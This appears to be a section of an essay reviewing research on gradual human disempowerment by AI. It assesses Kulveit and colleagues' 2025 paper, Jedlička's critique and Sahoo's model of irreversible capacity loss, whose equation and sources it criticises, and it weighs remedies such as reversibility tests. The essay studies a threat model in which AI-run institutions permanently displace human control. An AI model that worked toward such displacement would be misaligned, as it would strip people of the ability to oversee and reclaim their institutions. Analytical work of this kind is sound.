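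Kulveit and colleagues cite research on rentier states and bureaucracy, but their section listing things to measure cites no earlier work on measurement. Kim and colleagues cite V-Dem, Weber, Dahl, Lukes and the OECD handbook. They also cite Baldwin's warning against measuring power with a single number, but still plan to combine their dimensions into an index. RAND's model draws on social choice theory, and CORDA's developers followed the OECD's guidelines. The charge therefore fits Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 list much better than the later proposals.

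In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, says that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence use sociology, history and political science "only superficially". Jedlička objects that all their feedback loops make the loss worse and that society slides toward catastrophe without much opposition, even though new machines have often provoked revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

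This criticism is useful for measurement because the 2025 list includes no measure of strikes, protests or refusals to use AI. Governments have counted strikes since the nineteenth century, so the data would be easy to add.

But the criticism partly misses the original argument that resistance loses its force once institutions no longer need the people who resist. Jedlička cites Hollywood's screenwriters, who won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, when the studios still needed them to write scripts. A good indicator would therefore track what strikers gained as well as how many took part. If strikes of the same size won less each year, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

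Another reply to the charge of rediscovery comes from a reader of *Alignment Gaps*, who compares the charge to asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite research on mice. The post's author answers that researchers should at least search for closely related work, mention it, and say so if it doesn't apply. That standard seems fair, and the measurement section of the 2025 paper doesn't meet it.

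The field has not entirely ignored social scientists. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* called for their help in 2019, mainly to design experiments on people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how AI safety has since broadened to include governance and the safety of whole systems, in response to criticism that it had sidelined AI's effects on society.

The neglect has been mutual. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe". Social scientists also may not have a better instrument to offer. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that computer science needs the social sciences to map how AI changes human relations, but that the social sciences are nowhere near ready to do so.

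The safety researchers may have added the point, made in a comment on *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, that each specialist tends to assume a system outside their specialty will solve the problem. For example, an economist who expects wages to collapse might count on voters to redistribute the profits, while a political scientist who expects elections to matter less might count on workers' economic power. Testing these assumptions means tracking whether people are losing economic and political influence at the same time. That was already on the 2025 list, and researchers could start with older series such as labor's share of income and the responsiveness of policy to public opinion.

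### Could anyone tell that a loss was permanent?

The best argument for a new construct is that people might lose influence permanently, and that whatever gained it might not be human. Older instruments weren't built for either possibility. Democracy indexes record declines without distinguishing permanent from temporary ones, and they score institutions that people run. CORDA doesn't fill the gap, since it treats AI as a tool, although its developers say this may have to change as AI systems become more like actors with their own objectives.

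Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that a non-human actor would be so new. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) describes markets and bureaucracies as "vast, inhuman" information systems that have been expanding for two centuries. *AI as Social Technology* adds democracy, because democracy also simplifies complicated social relationships until people can act on them. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that thinking of these models mainly as intelligent agents is misconceived. They prefer to see the models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated.

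That description fits a chatbot that summarises a library better than it fits an agent that works alone for hours. Even if it is right about AI in general, AI-run institutions might not need people to run them, as markets and bureaucracies always have. One could measure this difference by estimating how much of an institution's work would continue if people stopped cooperating. That would give "non-human" a practical meaning without a debate about whether AI systems are really agents.

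Permanence is much harder to observe, because a score that has stayed low for decades can still rise. Portugal was a dictatorship from 1926 to 1974. An observer in 1970 would have had more than 40 years of discouraging data, yet by 1976 the country had a democratic constitution and an elected parliament.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates when a loss would become irreversible. In this model, governments chase visible crises and leave more and more decisions to AI, while people's capacity to challenge those decisions wastes away:

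next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Here D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 if people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, capacity falls by 17% a year. It halves in less than four years, and about 6% is left after 15 years and 2% after 20. Sahoo places the point of no return at 15 to 20 years.

The equation has no way for capacity to grow, so the model assumes the decline it is supposed to explain. If people also regained 10% of the capacity they had lost so far each year, capacity would settle at about 37% instead of heading toward zero. Sahoo also finds a threshold with a slower rate, at 40 to 50 years, and with a faster one, at 8 to 12 years, but all three versions leave out recovery.

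The rates come from older research on how organisations lose knowledge, and some of the sources don't support them:

- Sahoo says that a 1989 book tracked the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first modern private prison opened in 1992.
- For the loss of mental skills, Sahoo cites an article whose title begins "No temporal decay".
- As a real-world check, Sahoo says that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, since the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year.

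Older research could still supply useful estimates of how fast institutions lose skills, but someone would have to check it more carefully.

Sahoo also proposes five signs of lost capacity but sets no threshold for any of them. One is the time people take to decide divided by the time AI takes to make a recommendation. If officials always need ten days and an AI system speeds up from ten minutes to one, this ratio rises tenfold even though nothing about the officials has changed. The other signs are how long policy experts stay in their jobs, how often people challenge AI recommendations, whether institutions can coordinate without AI, and whether policy drifts toward goals that nobody endorsed. Governments already have data on how long their experts stay.

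A more promising approach is to measure what people could still do without AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this in theory for one person. It compares what the person can now expect to achieve with what they could have achieved if they had never had an AI adviser. It also considers the person's fallback, which is what they could secure by choosing without regard to the adviser's messages. In the model, this fallback shrinks as the adviser's influence grows, even if the person's goals stay the same. A patient with an excellent AI doctor might be healthier than ever but much less able to manage without it, and health statistics would show only the improvement.

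An institution could test its fallback by switching off its AI systems for a day each year and timing how long its staff take to get back to normal. Ecologists use a similar idea, because some ecosystems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. If an agency needed one day to recover in 2027, three in 2028 and nine in 2029, it would have good reason to worry. The test couldn't show for certain whether a tipping point was near, since some systems collapse without warning and others slow down without collapsing.

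Jedlička argues that expecting a technological turning point can itself cause enough political conflict to change or prevent it. If an alarming indicator led people to resist, and they kept their influence, the indicator would look like a false alarm. Researchers would need to record how people responded before judging whether the indicator had been wrong.

### Old and new remedies

Monitoring specific to AI is easier to justify if it leads to policies that existing measures don't already support. A falling labor share already strengthens the case for redistribution and stronger unions, and democratic audits recommend better oversight of governments. In a discussion of *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, one reader describes corruption, coercion and inequality as "human safety problems". On this view, we should try to understand why people behave badly and help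 them do better, and much of the research needed would not be about AI.

Three proposals look more specific to AI. One is a minimum level of human participation in important decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux suggest policymakers consider. It extends older law and doesn't differ from it in kind. Many assemblies already need a quorum. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing judgments of people's behavior on automated profiles, and barred officials and companies from relying on such profiles alone. The RAND proposal applies a similar idea to groups and entire fields such as defense.

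Limits on AI ownership, which Kulveit and colleagues mention, differ in kind from redistribution because a ban would exclude a whole category of owner rather than move wealth from some people to others. A distant precedent is an English statute of 1279 that restricted transfers of land to the Church, partly because the Church never died and so never owed the payments that lords collected when land passed to an heir. An AI system that owned property could also keep it indefinitely. For now, a ban would change very little, because AI systems don't own property and don't need to own a company to make its decisions.

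Tests of reversibility would make the biggest practical difference. They would check whether people could take back control of an institution, whereas an audit checks whether people control it today. Moon and Boudreaux say that to pass such a test, organisations would have to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating. This means paying people to keep skills that nobody currently needs. Few governments or companies would do that in response to a wage statistic or a democracy score.

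This too has small precedents. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of automation was weakening their skills. In the 2000s the US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, but it later brought the training back, partly because an enemy could disrupt GPS. The Navy was able to restore the training because other sailors had kept practicing the skill.

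Sahoo proposes something similar for governments, where only a supermajority could change the budgets for long-term expertise. The plan also includes more familiar measures, such as limits on companies' political spending. In Sahoo's simulations, formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the point of no return from about 18 years to 25, and protected budgets delay it to 38. These estimates come from the same flawed model, so they are weak evidence of how well either remedy would work.

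An institution has a stronger case for protecting unused skills when it has tested them. Suppose a city's benefits office finds that its staff now need three weeks to recover from a day without AI, up from three days the year before. The city could respond by keeping twenty caseworkers on manual cases. Its figures on wages, election turnout and successful appeals might all look healthy and give it no reason to do so.
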